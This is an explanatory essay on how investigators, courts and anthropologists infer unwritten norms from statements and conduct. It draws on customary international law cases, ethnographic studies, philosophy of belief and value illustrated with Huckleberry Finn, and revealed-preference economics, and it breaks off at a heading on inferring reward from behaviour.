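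A hypothesis that the investigator leaves off her list effectively has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Suppose the grandmother had bought haddock at the market that morning and scolded the father because it would now go to waste. If the investigator had thought of this, she might have put the probability of a rebuke, given the market-day explanation, at 0.2 instead of 0.02. The probability of the norm would then have ended at 0.39 instead of 0.74, and that of the market-day explanation at 0.52. She should check whether there is haddock in the fridge before calculating further.

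## How courts and legal anthropologists establish an unwritten rule

An investigator can report a probability of 0.74 that the Friday norm exists, but a judge has to decide whether an unwritten rule exists when the outcome of a case depends on it. Judges therefore need an agreed method for inferring a rule from conduct and statements. International lawyers have developed such a method in unusual detail, because states have no common legislature and much of the law between them is custom.

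### What states do and what they accept as law

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who work for the UN General Assembly, set out the standard test in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A rule of custom exists if:

1. there is a general practice among states;
2. states accept the practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

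A practice is general if it is consistent and enough states follow it, including those it most affects. Nobody could establish a rule about navigation, for example, without looking at what coastal states do. *Opinio juris* means that states act from a sense of legal right or duty. Governments lay out red carpets for visiting heads of state as a courtesy; they don't think the law requires it.

A judge has to find evidence for the practice and for its acceptance as law separately, and may not infer acceptance from the practice alone. The same document can be evidence of both. For example, a national court's ruling is an act of the state and may also explain what the state thought the law required.

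Because a state has no mind to examine, judges look for its *opinio juris* in public statements, diplomatic protests, military manuals and arguments in court. Conduct that a state keeps secret doesn't count as practice until other states learn of it. This reliance on what states make public puts the test closer to Dietrich and Spiekermann's account, in which people make norms by communicating, than to Gibbard's, which depends on what someone would sincerely avow.

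Some of the Commission's advice resembles Carcaterra's clues. Conduct that goes against a state's interests is better evidence of acceptance than conduct that serves them. Silence about another state's practice can also be evidence, but only if the silent state knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and had some reason to. A coastal state that says nothing while its neighbour fences off a shared fishing ground may well accept the neighbour's right to do so, but a landlocked state's silence is very weak evidence because it has little reason to object.

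### The collision, the seabed and the contras

In 1926 a French liner, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish steamer on the high seas. The steamer sank and eight people drowned, according to the *Dissenting Opinion by Lord Finlay*. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and tried Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that custom allowed only the state whose flag a ship flies to prosecute in such cases, and pointed out that other states hardly ever did.

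The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in 1927. Even if other states had usually refrained from prosecuting, that didn't show they felt obliged to. They might have thought it simpler to leave the case to the country where the ship and the witnesses were going. The court also noted that Italian and Belgian courts had heard such cases, apparently without protest from the flag states. Those states would probably have protested if they had believed they alone had the right to prosecute.

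The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court presumed that states were free to act unless a rule forbade it, so doubt about the rule counted against France. An investigator of norms has no such presumption. A 1958 treaty largely adopted the French position, but this doesn't prove that the court misread the custom, since states may write a rule into a treaty because custom lacks it.

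The *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 concerned how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the seabed. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos, in *North Sea Continental Shelf*, note that this was the International Court of Justice's first decision on dividing maritime zones beyond the territorial sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted a boundary at equal distances from the nearest coasts. Because Germany's coast curves inward, that boundary would have left Germany with a small share. A 1958 convention contained the equidistance rule, but Germany had not ratified it, so its neighbours argued that the rule had also become custom. They cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the rule.

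The court found this insufficient. More than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or were about to, so they were presumably following the treaty. Nothing showed that the rest had drawn their boundaries this way because they felt legally bound to. States may use equidistance because it is convenient.

Some of the dissenting judges thought this asked too much. Judge Tanaka argued that nobody can discover a government's motives for each act, so a court has to infer acceptance from the practice and the need for it. Judge Sørensen endorsed the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht's earlier proposal to treat uniform conduct as evidence of *opinio juris* unless someone shows that it had another cause. This would make custom much easier to prove, but it would shift the burden of proof to whoever denies the rule. In the seabed cases, Germany would have had to explain why other countries had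 drawn their boundaries as they did.

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) raised the opposite difficulty, because states often broke the rule in question. The United States had armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and mined the country's harbours. It had accepted the court's jurisdiction on a condition that prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter, so they had to ask whether custom also prohibited the use of force.

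States had used force many times since 1945, but the court held that conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule, provided that states treat departures from it as breaches and not as signs of a new rule. When a state defends its conduct by claiming an exception, it supports the rule even if the exception doesn't apply. The United States said it was helping to defend El Salvador against attack. If it had thought that states were free to use force as they liked, it would not have needed this justification.

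Governments can make such excuses insincerely, much as the factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. An insincere excuse is still evidence of what a government believes other governments expect. The legal test would therefore identify a rule even under pluralistic ignorance among governments, as Bicchieri's account does in the village of reluctant parents.

The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato criticised the judgment in 1987 for relying on what states said, especially in General Assembly resolutions, and barely examining what they did. The objection is serious because a government gives up little by voting for a resolution against force. Excuses are somewhat better evidence, since a government makes them about its own conduct and may have to defend them. They still leave the content of the rule unclear, because a rule against force forbids much less if its exception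 for self-defence is very broad than if it is narrow.

### How can a practice start out as law?

The two-part test seems to make it impossible for a custom to begin without a mistake:

1. A practice becomes custom only if states follow it in the belief that the law requires or permits it.
2. Until the custom exists, there is no such law.
3. The first states to follow the practice in that belief must therefore be wrong.

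One reply is that the test is for finding rules that already exist, and a judge can establish that states accept a rule today without knowing how they came to accept it. The Commission took roughly this position. The United Nations' *Identification of customary international law* (2018) records that in 2013 the Commission replaced "Formation and evidence" in the title of its topic with "Identification". This approach is enough for a judge in an easy case. But when a rule is new, deciding whether it exists yet involves some view of how rules come to exist, and the Commission concedes in its commentary that the two questions can't always be separated.

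The philosopher John Finnis gave a better reply in 1980. He argued that the first states need only think that a common rule on the matter is desirable and that this practice would be a suitable one. They need not believe that the law already exists. Later, when enough states share that view and act on it, they can correctly treat the rule as binding. The law of the seabed developed in roughly this way. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast and called the claim reasonable and just. Other states made similar claims and few objected, and by 1969 the court could treat a coastal state's right to its shelf as settled law.

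On this view, *opinio juris* changes over time from "let this be the rule" to "this is the rule", and judges must decide when the change is complete without an exact threshold. Dietrich and Spiekermann's account of social norms avoids the circle in the same way, since people can express a wish that some conduct be obligatory without believing that it already is.

### Looking for law in trouble

Anthropologists have often studied societies with no written judgments or official statements. In 1933 Adamson Hoebel, a graduate student at Columbia University, wanted to study the law of the Plains Indians, but his department doubted that they had any, or that they could state their norms if they did. Twining (1973), in *Law and Anthropology*, recounts that Karl Llewellyn, a professor at the law school, suggested avoiding both problems by studying how people settled disputes, which every society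 has. Hoebel could then leave aside whether to call the result law.

In *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), Llewellyn and Hoebel described three ways to learn a society's law. An investigator can collect the rules people state, observe what they regularly do, or study *trouble cases*, in which somebody has a grievance and others have to deal with it. They used all three but thought trouble cases were the safest. People may state a rule that nobody would enforce, and a regular practice may be only a habit. In a dispute, the parties have something to lose, they argue about what should have happened, and somebody has to choose between their claims.

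In one of their cases, a man borrowed a horse from Wolf Lies Down, who was away, and left his bow and arrow as a sign that he had taken it. A year later he hadn't returned the horse. Wolf Lies Down asked his military society, the Elk Soldiers, for help, and they sent for the borrower, who apologised and offered Wolf Lies Down a second horse as well. The Elk Soldiers then announced that from now on nobody could borrow a horse without asking, and that they would whip anyone who refused to give one back.

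The case is good evidence of a norm after the announcement, but it doesn't show that the Cheyenne had previously forbidden such borrowing. People sometimes make a new rule when they settle a dispute, so an investigator can't always infer an older norm from the outcome. The record is also a problem, because Llewellyn and Hoebel relied on what elderly people told them about events many years earlier, and Twining notes that history and myth were hard to separate. Storytellers probably remembered the cases that made a good story.

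### Looking where there is no trouble

The anthropologist J. F. Holleman found all three routes useful but none sufficient. In *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law* (1973), he describes talking with a headman and some neighbours in Zululand in 1938 about a goat that a young woman had bought with money from her pottery. The men first said the goat was hers. When questioned further, they agreed that it was really her husband's, that he could sell it without asking her, and that this was the law of the Zulu. Holleman asked for an example, and the headman answered that no man would do it, because he would be like a rogue stealing from his wife.

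Later a husband did sell some of his wife's chickens without her consent, and bought himself a shirt. She complained, but a dispute seldom tests only one rule, and the headman's gathering also heard about the husband's drinking, the wife's temper and years of neglect on both sides. The headman scolded them both for failing to live peaceably, and never said whether the husband had the right to sell the chickens.

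Holleman therefore distrusted attempts to check stated rules against outcomes one by one. The anthropologist Leopold Pospisil had listed some 120 rules of the Kapauku of New Guinea and found that more than half of the disputes he recorded ended differently from what the rules prescribed. Pospisil concluded that rules which decisions didn't confirm were dead. Holleman thought it more likely that other considerations had entered the disputes. His explanation is plausible, especially since Pospisil's rules often specified an exact penalty, but it could be used to dismiss any evidence against a stated rule. An investigator who uses it should be able to name the other consideration.

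Holleman describes a land dispute among the Hera, in what is now Zimbabwe. In 1946 a man he calls M began to clear a field that N had left eight to ten years before. N protested that he meant to return. Several groups of informants had already told Holleman that the former occupier always has the better claim, and he had seen newcomers give way without a fight. Yet the headman decided for M, giving as his reason that N had never told anyone of his plans, and some of the same informants now said the decision was right. Months later Holleman's assistant heard another explanation at a beer party, that N was a troublemaker and the headman hadn't wanted him back.

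An investigator who knew only about the trial would have learned the wrong rule about land, or at least an unreliable one. Land was plentiful, so there were hardly any other disputes to compare with the trial. The gossip isn't conclusive either, since N had just caused trouble at the party where the assistant heard it. The Hera's general statements may also have left out an exception they accepted for owners who stay silent too long.

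Holleman's remedy was to study *trouble-less cases* as well, such as ordinary marriages, loans of cattle and transfers of land. These are far more numerous than disputes, and people judge disputes by what normally happens. An undisputed transfer may reflect only habit, but many such transactions took place in front of a headman or relatives who could have challenged them. Their consent is better evidence than the transfer alone, just as a state's silence is better evidence when the state knows about a practice and has an interest in it. Max Gluckman went further in defending stated rules, arguing in *Limitations of the Case Method in the Study of Tribal Law* (1973) that an investigator may be unable to analyse a dispute at all without a list of them.

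### Living customary law in South Africa

Colonial officials and courts in South Africa wrote down much of what they took to be African customary law. Judges could easily look up this written version, and they kept applying it after people's practices had changed. Since the end of apartheid, the Constitutional Court has distinguished this official version from *living* customary law, the rules that communities observe now. Mmusinyane (2009), in *The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws*, notes that millions of South Africans regulate their lives by customary law, all of which is subject to the constitution.

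The leading case concerned the Valoyi of Limpopo, whose custom barred women from becoming chief. As Quimbee's *Shilubana and Others v. Nwamitwa* explains, Chief Fofoza Nwamitwa died in 1968 without a son, so his brother Richard succeeded him instead of Fofoza's daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana. In 1996 the royal family resolved that, under the new constitution, a woman could be chief and that the position should go to Shilubana. After Richard died in 2001, his son Sidwell claimed the position under the old rule, and two lower courts agreed with him.

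The Constitutional Court reversed their decisions in 2008. Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022) lists all nine judges who heard the case as joining the ruling. They held that a court should consider a community's present practice as well as its traditions, and that past practice can't settle the matter if the community has changed its rule. An older South African test required a custom to be long established and uniformly observed, so a court applying it could not have recognized any recent change. According to the Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality*, the court also weighed the change against legal certainty and the protection of rights, and found that neither outweighed it.

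The "present practice" in this case consisted mainly of decisions by the royal family and the traditional council, not a regular pattern of behavior, because no woman had yet led the Valoyi. If those bodies had the authority to change the rule, their decisions established the current rule. The decisions were weaker evidence of what ordinary Valoyi accepted, and Sidwell also had supporters. An investigator studying accepted norms would have wanted to hear from people outside the royal family, including women who had never had a say in choosing a chief.

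The Constitutional Court of South Africa looked more widely for evidence in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another* (2013), where it had to decide whether a Tsonga man who takes a second wife must involve the first. After the hearing it asked for more evidence and received statements from people in such marriages, traditional leaders and scholars, who didn't all agree. The majority concluded that Tsonga custom required the husband to inform his first wife and that, since he hadn't, the second marriage was invalid. For the sake of equality, it then developed the custom to require the first wife's consent in future marriages. Further witnesses could have undermined the finding that husbands had a duty to inform, because it was about what people accepted, but not the consent requirement, which the judges imposed themselves.

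When a practice is changing, an act can be either a breach of the old rule or the first instance of a new one. What people say about the act helps show which it is. In the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed an exception to the rule against force, which left the rule in force. The Valoyi royal family openly declared that the rule about women had changed. If they had said they were making an exception for Shilubana because her father had no son, her appointment would have been evidence that the old rule still applied.

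## Deciding what to follow when words and conduct conflict

The Valoyi royal family announced that it was changing a rule, so the court could tell what the family's decision meant. People rarely give such an explanation when they act against what they have said. The father of the Friday family tells the priest that his family never eats meat on Fridays, then serves pork. An investigator who has confirmed both facts still has to find out why they conflict. A friend who is cooking for him next Friday also has to decide whether to go by his words or his conduct.

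### Why he served the pork

Each of six common explanations predicts something different about what else the father does.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Weakness of will: he thinks he shouldn't, but gives in. | He feels guilty even if nobody knows, and tries to prevent a repeat. |
| Hypocrisy: he professes the norm only for what it gains him. | He hides the pork and regrets it only if someone catches him. |
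| An unstated exception: his norm allows pork on this occasion. | He serves it openly, gives a reason without embarrassment, and allows other families the same exception. |
| A norm in the course of changing: he repeats the old words out of habit. | People breach the norm more openly each year, and only the oldest object. |
| Pressure: somebody makes him serve it. | He goes back to fish once that person has gone. |
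| An ideal he does not yet practise. | He keeps more Fridays than he used to, and admires families who keep them all. |

Guilt is the usual sign of weakness of will, but people can also feel guilty about breaking norms they have given up. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a man whose upbringing left him averse to divorce, although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. He may feel guilty if he leaves. Asking whether he thinks the guilt is deserved would help show whether he still accepts the norm. If he has children, he will probably want them to feel the same guilt if he thinks it is deserved, and hope they don't if he thinks it is left over from his childhood.

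In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton separates two failings that people call weakness of will. *Akrasia* is acting against what one judges best at the time. Irresolution is dropping a resolution without good reason. If the father vowed not to eat meat on Fridays but persuaded himself at the stove that one chop would do no harm, he was irresolute but not akratic. His regret the next morning doesn't show what he thought while he was eating, so the investigator needs to ask about that as well.

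A hypocrite and a weak-willed man may both hide the pork, the hypocrite to protect his reputation and the weak-willed man out of shame. They are easier to tell apart when following the norm takes no effort. If somebody else has cooked fish and nobody is watching, the weak-willed man will gladly eat it, but the hypocrite has no reason to prefer it to the ham.

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) points out that an investigator could save any generalisation about a person by making an exception for every case that doesn't fit. He suggests, roughly, rejecting an exception if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. The father's norm might well have an exception for his daughter's birthday. If it also needs exceptions for visitors, bad weather and football matches, saying that he accepts it no longer helps anyone predict his dinners or his reactions.

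Pressure can affect the father's words as well as his conduct. He may serve pork because a rich uncle insists on it, or say he accepts the norm because the priest is listening. The investigator should therefore check what he does when the uncle is away and what he says when the priest isn't listening. This can still mislead her if he has given in for so long that he now likes pork on Fridays, or if he doesn't believe the pressure has gone.

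It can also be hard to tell whether abstaining is a norm the father accepts but breaks or an ideal he hopes to reach. People blame one another for failing to do what is required, but usually not for falling short of an ideal. If he admires families who abstain every Friday and thinks no worse of the others, he may regard abstaining as admirable without accepting a norm that requires it.

Words and conduct can also conflict because of weak motivation or forgetfulness. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book but doesn't send it because it is freezing outside. She cares about promises enough to feel guilty but not enough to walk to the post office. Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed but still drives towards it two mornings in a row. A timely reminder would change what Ben does, but it wouldn't help Mary,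 who already knows what she promised.

### What he would stand by in a calm moment

Even a correct explanation may not tell the friend what the father values. Watson argues that what a person values can differ from what he most strongly wants. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. On this view, a person's values are the principles and aims he would say define a good and defensible life if he were calm and not deceiving himself. If the father would include the Friday norm among them, he values keeping it, and the pork shows only that something else moved him.

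This explains how people can act intentionally and still fail to do what they value. A kleptomaniac steals intentionally, but his urge to steal may be unrelated to what he thinks is worth doing.

Harry Frankfurt reached a similar view by a different route in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. He imagined two drug addicts who always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. By taking sides, he identifies with that desire and can say that the craving is a force other than his own. The other addict doesn't care which desire wins. A record of only how often each man took the drug would not distinguish them. People who keep clicking on gossip they wish they didn't read are in a milder version of the first man's position.

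Watson objects that a wish about one's own desires is just another desire. Frankfurt needs to explain why this one represents the person, who might not care about it either. In *Free Agency*, Watson instead starts from judgements about which actions are worth taking. But according to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, this may only move the problem, because one can still ask why those judgements deserve more authority than desires do.

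An investigator need not settle that dispute, but two of Watson's concessions matter to her. He admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have an articulate conception of the good. His test will therefore miss unspoken norms, such as the one Sacco attributed to French lawyers. He also allows that if a supposed value never inclines someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, that counts against the claim that he holds it. So if the father eats pork every Friday, even when fish is already on the table, his calm and sincere words are not enough to show that he accepts the norm.

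### How he lives

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, gives conduct and feeling more weight than Watson does, though he writes about beliefs rather than norms. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals, and argues the point with his uncle. But Daniel defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and has to make an effort to be nice to the man who clears the tables, an effort that usually seems forced and is sometimes condescending. Schwitzgebel denies that Daniel fully believes what he says, because to believe something fully, a person must generally act, react and feel as though it were true.

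The argument for this is openly practical. The facts about Daniel don't settle how to use the word "believe", so philosophers can choose. Schwitzgebel thinks they should reserve such an important word for what matters most, and that how people live matters more than what they would endorse. He also hopes this usage will make it harder for people like Daniel to think well of themselves merely for holding admirable opinions. Telling Daniel that he doesn't believe what he says might make him defensive, but Schwitzgebel replies that the evidence is mixed on whether gentleness or confrontation works better.

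On this view, someone can break a norm without rejecting it. The relevant pattern includes feelings and thoughts as well as conduct, as Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* emphasises. Frankfurt's unwilling addict struggles against taking the drug, fails and is miserable about it, so much of what he does and feels fits a norm against taking it. If a father cheerfully eats pork every Friday, much less of what he does and feels fits a norm against doing so.

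Schwitzgebel also notes that people attribute beliefs both to report what someone would say and to predict or explain what he does. Daniel's uncle wants to know what Daniel will argue at dinner, whereas two caretakers gossiping about him care more about how he will treat them. Daniel might later side with the caretakers. Schwitzgebel imagines him at sixty, after years of bad jobs under horrid bosses, saying that deep down he hadn't believed what he said at thirty.

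### When there is no simple answer

Sometimes a person's words, reactions and conduct are so divided that neither "yes" nor "no" accurately answers whether they hold a view. In Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, their good essays surprise her, and her bias affects her grading.

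Philosophers have proposed at least four simpler descriptions of such people. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes in equality, and that her other reactions come from habits and associations. David Hunter's view implies that she believes the opposite of what she says, and Brie Gertler's view implies that she believes both. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the idea that people's confidence changes with the situation, as when someone says death is not bad and then trembles when it seems near.

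Rowbottom's view fits a person who is egalitarian on some occasions and biased on others, but it fits Juliet and Daniel less well because they can show both tendencies at once. Daniel, for example, can lecture a housekeeper on the evils of snobbery in a snobbish tone.

Schwitzgebel calls Juliet's belief "in-between" and compares her to a computer that is reliable except just after printing. Whether to call it reliable depends on whether the borrower wants to play games or print a dissertation. Similarly, someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can assume that she believes in equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class should assume that she doesn't. A careful description would list what she does and feels in various situations, and more data would lengthen the list without settling whether she believes in equality.

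### Correcting both

The father may never have compared what he tells the priest with what he cooks, so one could say that neither shows what he values until he does. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The father might conclude that he should stop serving pork, that Fridays don't matter to him after all, or that the norm should allow exceptions for birthdays.

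Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, similarly recommends that people check their principles against their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into nearly a pacifist. But Bennett thinks principles should sometimes override sympathy. He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things there should not have let them turn him into a pacifist.

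Reflection seems the best of these tests for the father himself, or for someone advising him. It is less useful for describing the norms he accepts now, because he might accept different ones after reflecting. An investigator who reflects on his behalf may also attribute her own conclusions to him. Even his own conclusions might depend on whether he started from a sermon or from a happy memory of roast pork.

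### A man who professes equality

Suppose Martin, who runs an engineering firm, sincerely says that women are as able as men and that everyone ought to judge them by the same standard. But he is surprised when a woman solves a hard problem, and he gives most of the difficult projects to men. Schwitzgebel writes that if he himself didn't treat women as well as men, he wouldn't have earned the right to say he fully believes in their equality.

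On Watson's view, Martin values equal treatment if he would stand by it in a calm moment and it sometimes motivates him. For Frankfurt, it matters whether Martin wants to be rid of his reactions. On the dispositional view, Martin accepts the norm only in part, and perhaps no simple answer is accurate.

An investigator could learn more by showing Martin a list of who got which projects. If he is dismayed and changes how he assigns them, he probably valued equal treatment and had failed to practise it. If he invents an exception for each case (one woman has small children, another seemed tired), it becomes harder to credit him with the norm. His reaction wouldn't prove what he valued beforehand, since seeing the list might have changed his mind.

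A woman deciding whether to work for Martin should go by how he treats the women he already employs, because his words are a poor guide to his conduct. If she takes the job and he passes her over, she can still criticise him by holding him to what he said, since he has already endorsed that standard.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned to see helping a slave escape as a kind of theft. As they approach free territory, he feels so guilty that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

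Bennett sees this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All the reasons Huck considers, such as what he owes Jim's owner, favour turning Jim in. Only his feelings stop him, and he has no argument to support them. On this reading, Huck accepts the norm of returning slaves and breaks it out of what he takes to be weakness.

Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit in one version of the story. While they travel, he keeps noticing that Jim is a person much like himself, although he never thinks it through. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would find unthinkable. If seeing Jim this way makes Huck reluctant to betray him, Huck acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, hold that praise and blame depend on how deeply a motive is integrated into someone's whole personality, so a motive that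 Huck disowns can reveal more about him than a principle he recites.

Holton doubts that Huck has a settled judgement to act against. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong. Huck also reckons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so his guilt is poor evidence that he accepts the norm of returning slaves.

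Later chapters complicate all three readings. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that Huck goes along when his friend Tom Sawyer drags out Jim's escape from a locked cabin for three weeks. Huck shows no concern as the boys fill the cabin with rats and snakes and damage Jim's teeth by hiding metal in his food. Earlier, when Jim planned to free his children, Huck had sympathised with their owner.

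Clarke also finds what looks like an unstated exception. Huck keeps his promise not to report Jim, and his conscience doesn't object until several chapters later. Jim had run away because his owner was about to sell him down the river, far from his family. Huck disapproved of separating families this way, and many white Missourians had qualms about sending slaves to the harsher plantations downriver. Huck may have thought it acceptable to protect a man from such a sale, even though he thought it wrong to help a slave become free.

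If Bennett is right about Huck's principles, Watson's test suggests that Huck values returning Jim, and that a friend who wanted to help him live by his values should therefore have helped him do it. Most readers will reject this and treat his conduct as the better guide to what he values, but they may do so mainly because they agree with his conduct. If a boy sincerely condemned slavery but found himself unable to shelter a runaway because of a disgust he couldn't explain, few people would say the disgust reflected his true values. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their motives should stop talking about real selves. This seems sensible for an investigator too, since she can report what Huck says, what he does and how he feels about it without referring to his real self.

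Reflective equilibrium doesn't give her a result either, because Huck never tries to reach it. He decides to do whatever "come handiest at the time". Guessing what he would have concluded after careful thought means imagining a boy with different habits of mind.

### Whether to follow a norm that people accept

The difference between an accepted norm and a right one is plain in the case of slavery:

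1. White Missourians in the 1840s generally accepted a norm that people must return runaway slaves. They stated it, enforced it and felt guilty about breaking it.
2. The norm was unjust, and people ought not to have followed it.
3. The fact that people accept a norm therefore does not establish that anyone ought to follow it.

Twain remembered that in his schooldays nobody around him criticised slavery and the local preachers said God approved of it. An investigator in his town would have found that words, conduct and reactions agreed, at least among white people. Twain added that if the slaves objected, they were wise and said nothing. They were under pressure to stay silent, so their silence was hardly evidence that they accepted the norm.

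Acceptance can still help give people a reason to act. If everyone in a country drives on the left, a visitor should too, because driving on the right could kill somebody. A guest of the Friday family has a weaker reason not to bring ham, since it would only upset his hosts. In both cases the reason depends on a further premise, about safety or courtesy, that doesn't apply to returning runaways.

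A more ambitious defence of accepted norms is that a practice can contain moral knowledge that its followers can't put into words. Holton compares this to cycling. To turn right, a cyclist briefly turns the handlebars left, which makes the bicycle lean right. Most cyclists do this reliably without knowing it. If a reformer made them steer the way they think they do, they would fall off. Likewise, people may have good reasons for a norm even if none of them can state those reasons, so a critic shouldn't dismiss the norm merely because they defend it badly.

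The possibility that a practice contains hidden wisdom is a reason for caution, but it supports some norms much more than others. Cyclists learn because they fall when they steer badly. Slaveholders did not suffer most of the harm that their norm caused, and the people who did suffer it risked punishment if they complained. A norm that lasts under such conditions may show only that it suits those who enforce it. Anyone who appeals to the hidden wisdom of a practice should therefore be able to explain how people would have discovered its mistakes.

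Feelings can also hold moral knowledge. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues that many everyday moral responses to other people don't depend on moral beliefs. But an unjust norm can also shape what people feel, as Huck's sympathy for the owner of Jim's children shows. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, is a far worse case. Bennett thought Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it. Holton disputes this because Himmler also said, in the speech Bennett quotes, that Germans owed decency only to people of their own blood. Clarke concludes that people can't rely on sympathy to overcome wrongful assumptions and need conscious deliberation to do so.

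Twain did recall one reaction that was wiser than the norms around him. When he was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly, and the slave died within an hour. The boy knew that the man had a right to kill his slave, yet it seemed to him "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". Twain wrote that nobody in the village approved of the killing, though nobody said much about it. If an investigator had asked the villagers about their norms, they would probably have described the owner's right. She would have had to notice how they behaved after the slave died to learn that they also disapproved.

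## Inferring values from choices

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose rather than from what they say. Computer scientists do something similar when they train programs on records of human behaviour. Both methods can predict what people do well, but they tend to describe whatever moves a person as a preference, even a norm she follows against her own wishes.

### When choices add up to a ranking

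The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of *revealed preference* in 1938. On its strictest reading, saying that a woman prefers fish to pork means only that she chooses fish when she could have had pork. A *choice function*, written C, gives what she would choose from each set of options, or menu. For example, C({fish, pork, omelette}) = {fish} means that she takes the fish when all three are available. If she would be equally happy to choose either of two dishes, the set on the right contains both.

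Suppose an economist knows what she would choose from every possible menu. He can summarise her choices as a single ranking, with ties allowed, if and only if they meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on preferences:

1. Property α: if she chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it.
2. Property β: if she chooses two options from a menu, then from any larger menu she chooses both of them or neither.

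Together these are equivalent to the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, if she ever chooses fish when pork is available, then whenever both are on the menu, she chooses pork only if she also chooses fish.

A real record covers only some menus, so satisfying the weak axiom doesn't guarantee that a ranking fits the choices. Suppose someone takes fish over pork, pork over an omelette, and an omelette over fish, and never faces all three at once. No two of these choices break the axiom, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. In 1966 the economist Marcel Richter stated a stronger condition that also excludes such cycles.

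Economists disagree about what the ranking describes. Some treat it as only a summary of choices, while others think preferences are states of mind that help cause those choices. The difference matters to anyone inferring norms, because a ranking with fish at the top would summarise the Friday family's dinners equally well whether they accept a norm or simply enjoy haddock.

### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without looking beyond them, to her objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let x stand for taking nothing, y for taking the first apple and z for taking the second:

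C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices violate property α. She chooses y from the larger menu, so property α requires her to choose it from the smaller one too, where it is still available, but she chooses x. A ranking that fit both choices would have to put taking the apple both above and below taking nothing.

She would like an apple in both cases, but a norm of politeness forbids taking the last one. An observer could check this by leaving her alone in the kitchen with a single apple. If she had stopped liking apples, she would leave it there, and she still wouldn't take one if a second apple were added.

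People can violate property α without following a norm. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but chooses to go home when the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine. These choices have the same form as the guest's, but here the person has learned something about the acquaintance from the larger menu. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and this supports Sen's argument.

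### Describing the options differently

One reply is that the economist has described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another. If the guest ranks taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third, her choices are consistent.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, develop a general version of this reply and explain a problem with it. If the description of every option includes the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Everyone then passes the test, however erratic their choices, so passing it is uninformative. To avoid this, the economist has to decide which differences between menus matter to the guest. He can do that only if he already knows that she cares about not taking the last piece. Redescription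 therefore lets him accommodate a norm only after he has found it by other means.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the apples as they are and add a list of forbidden choices. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids choosing y from {x, y}. Her ranking then has to explain only her choices among permitted options, so it can put an apple above nothing. This usefully separates what she wants from what she thinks she may do. But if the economist writes the list after seeing her choices, this method can also fit any record, because he can forbid everything she didn't choose.

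Bhattacharyya and her colleagues also object that this model assumes people never break the norm. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one in five years may take the last mango, though he would have left the last pear.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

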